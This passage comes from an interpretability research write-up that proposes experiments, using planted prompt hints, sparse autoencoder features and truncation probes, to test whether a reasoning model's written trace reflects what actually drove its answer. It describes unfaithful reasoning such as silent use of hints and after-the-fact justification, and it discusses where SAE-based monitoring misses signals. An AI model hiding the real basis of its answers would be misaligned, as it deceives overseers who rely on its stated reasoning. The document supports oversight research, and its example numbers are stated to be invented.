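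Overlap alone poorly predicted $\Delta p$. Examples with above-median similarity between the two runs had an above-median $\Delta p$ only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some features with a large effect corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

However, $\Delta p$ measures something different from faithfulness as defined above. If a model settles on option B as soon as it has processed the question and then writes a justification, the features behind B would be active in both runs. Removing them would lower the probability of B, so $\Delta p$ would be high. CIR would be close to zero because the trace didn't change the answer, so the two measures would give opposite results for a clear case of after-the-fact justification.

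The choice of examples makes this more likely. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer directly and after reasoning, to avoid mixing faithfulness with gains in accuracy. But a trace is least necessary for those questions. Their test shows that the model uses the same internal features in both ways of answering, but not whether the text describes those features. Testing that requires a case where the researcher already knows one cause of the answer.

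### A proposed experiment with a planted hint

A hint in the prompt can provide that known cause. Other researchers have long planted hints and checked whether the trace acknowledges them. The experiment proposed below adds sparse autoencoder features to that test, and its numbers are invented. ORZ-7B, which has 28 layers and a public base model, would be a suitable model.

1. **Write the prompts.** Choose several hundred multiple-choice problems that the model usually gets right. Add a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. Make another version in which the professor favours a different wrong option, and one that mentions the professor and option C without recommending it.

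2. **Measure the hint's effect.** Sample 20 traces for each version. Suppose the model chooses C in 5% of traces without the hint and 60% with it. If the hint barely changes the answers, there is nothing for the features to explain, and the problems need to be harder.

3. **Label the traces.** Have people decide whether each trace gives the hint as a reason, without showing them the results of any edit. "The professor says C, but I'll work it out" mentions the hint without admitting to relying on it, so it needs its own label.

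4. **Find the features.** Train SAEs at layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 on whole traces, including traces with hints. Compare traces that followed the hint with traces that ignored the same hint, using only positions before the text names the professor or an option, to limit the confound from wording. Discard features that are just as active without the hint, since they may only reflect a hard problem. Discard features that respond to only one hinted option too, since they may only represent "C".

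5. **Remove them on new problems.** Set the features to zero from the hint onwards while the model writes a fresh trace. Do the same with other features of similar strength, following the controls for steering experiments. Record the answer and whether the trace mentions the hint.

If $b$ is the share of traces that choose the hinted option without a hint, $h$ the share with one, and $r$ the share with the hint present but the features removed, the part of the hint's effect that removal undoes is

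$$u=\frac{h-r}{h-b}$$

If $b=5\%$, $h=60\%$ and $r=25\%$, removing the features undoes 35 of the 55 points, or 64%. If removing the comparison features lowers the share only to 55%, that undoes 5 points, or 9%, and the first set of features has passed a demanding test.

Sampling alone can change a single answer, so "changes" in the table means that the share of answers choosing the hinted option falls clearly more than it does when the comparison features are edited. The columns refer to the traces the model wrote before any edit.

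| | Trace gives the hint as a reason | Trace doesn't mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal changes the answer** | The text agrees with the internal evidence about the hint | The model used the hint silently |
| **Removal doesn't change the answer** | The SAE missed how the model used the hint, or the model didn't need the hint it cited | The SAE missed a silent use, or the model ignored the hint |

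Agreement in the top left covers only the hint, so the rest of the trace could still be invented. Results in the top right are the clearest evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

The meaning of the bottom row depends on the result of step 2. If the hint raised the share of answers that were C from 5% to 60%, the model must have used it, and the features were the wrong ones or incomplete. If the hint had no effect, a trace that cites it includes a reason that didn't matter, and omitting it leaves out nothing important.

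Step 2 reveals silent use only because the researcher planted the hint and can remove it. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which detail of a long prompt influenced an answer, so features may still be needed. Researchers can use planted hints to test whether features detect this kind of influence, but the method would be useful only if it also worked for types of hint absent from the search, such as an answer left in a file's metadata.

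Counting how often the edited traces mention the hint is also useful. If removing the features stops the model from mentioning the professor but leaves its answers unchanged, the features probably control what the model writes about the hint, not whether it uses it. This result seems most likely at layer 28, where an edit to the layer's output can affect only the next token. Another run could keep the finished trace and remove the features only while the model gives its answer. If the model still chooses C, the hint is probably influencing the answer through the text the model has already written.

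Running the same prompts on the base model and several checkpoints would show whether reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use a hint without mentioning it. Outcome rewards don't directly favor mentioning a hint or concealing it, so any trend would have to come from side effects of training, such as shorter traces or a more uniform style.

### When the model settles on an answer

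The same prompts and SAEs could show whether the model has settled on its answer before the trace ends. The researcher would cut each trace off at every tenth of its length, make the model answer, and note when the answer stops changing. Suppose that, for a trace of 2,000 tokens, the model answers C at every cutoff from token 200 onwards, but the trace first names C at token 1,700. A linear probe or a set of features for each option could then show whether C is represented in the model's activations during the 1,500 tokens in between.

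An early answer might be provisional. To test this, the researcher could insert a correct line at token 1,000 that clearly supports option B. If the model is still working out the problem, the line should often change its answer. If the answer stays at C however strongly the line supports B, the remaining text has little influence on it.

The search should include the middle layers, because the late layers may hold little information about the final answer at positions where the next token doesn't depend on it. If a probe finds C at layer 16 but not at layer 27, that doesn't mean the model's answer has changed.

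### Whether stated doubt reflects uncertainty

Galichin and colleagues labelled one group of features in their distilled model "uncertainty" because of the text that activates them. To test whether a model that writes "Hmm, I'm not sure" is actually uncertain, a researcher could stop a trace at the end of a step, sample 50 continuations, and count how often each final answer appears. If 48 of the 50 agree, the outcome is nearly certain at that point, even if the text expresses doubt. If the most common answer appears only 20 times, the outcome is still highly uncertain.

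This spread is a better measure of uncertainty about the answer than the next-token probabilities are. A model may split its probability between "So" and "Thus" when the answer is certain, or put nearly all of it on "the" when the answer isn't.

With this measure, the researcher can compare steps that are equally likely to lead to "Wait" and check whether an uncertainty feature is stronger where the continuations disagree. If it is, the feature carries information about the model's real uncertainty. If it follows only the doubtful wording, the doubt may be a habit of style. The hints can also test this. If a hint makes 48 of 50 continuations agree on C but the model still writes "maybe" as often as before, the written doubt misrepresents how settled the answer is.

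### What an SAE can miss

If the search in step 4 finds nothing, the model may still have used the hint. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may miss distributed or entangled representations. The signal could also be too rare in the training text to get a feature, or be at a layer or position that nobody examined. If it lies in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, a linear probe trained on the leftover vector could find it. Even when the search finds the right features, removing them may change nothing if other parts of the model compensate.

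The planted hints make it possible to say how weak the evidence from an empty search is. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it 50% likely that a model silently used some cue, and the method finds 60% of real cases without false alarms. After an empty search, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1}\approx 29\%$$

To bring it below 5%, the method would have to find about 95% of real cases. The rate measured with planted hints is probably too high to use here, because the researcher chose the hints and knew how to look for them.
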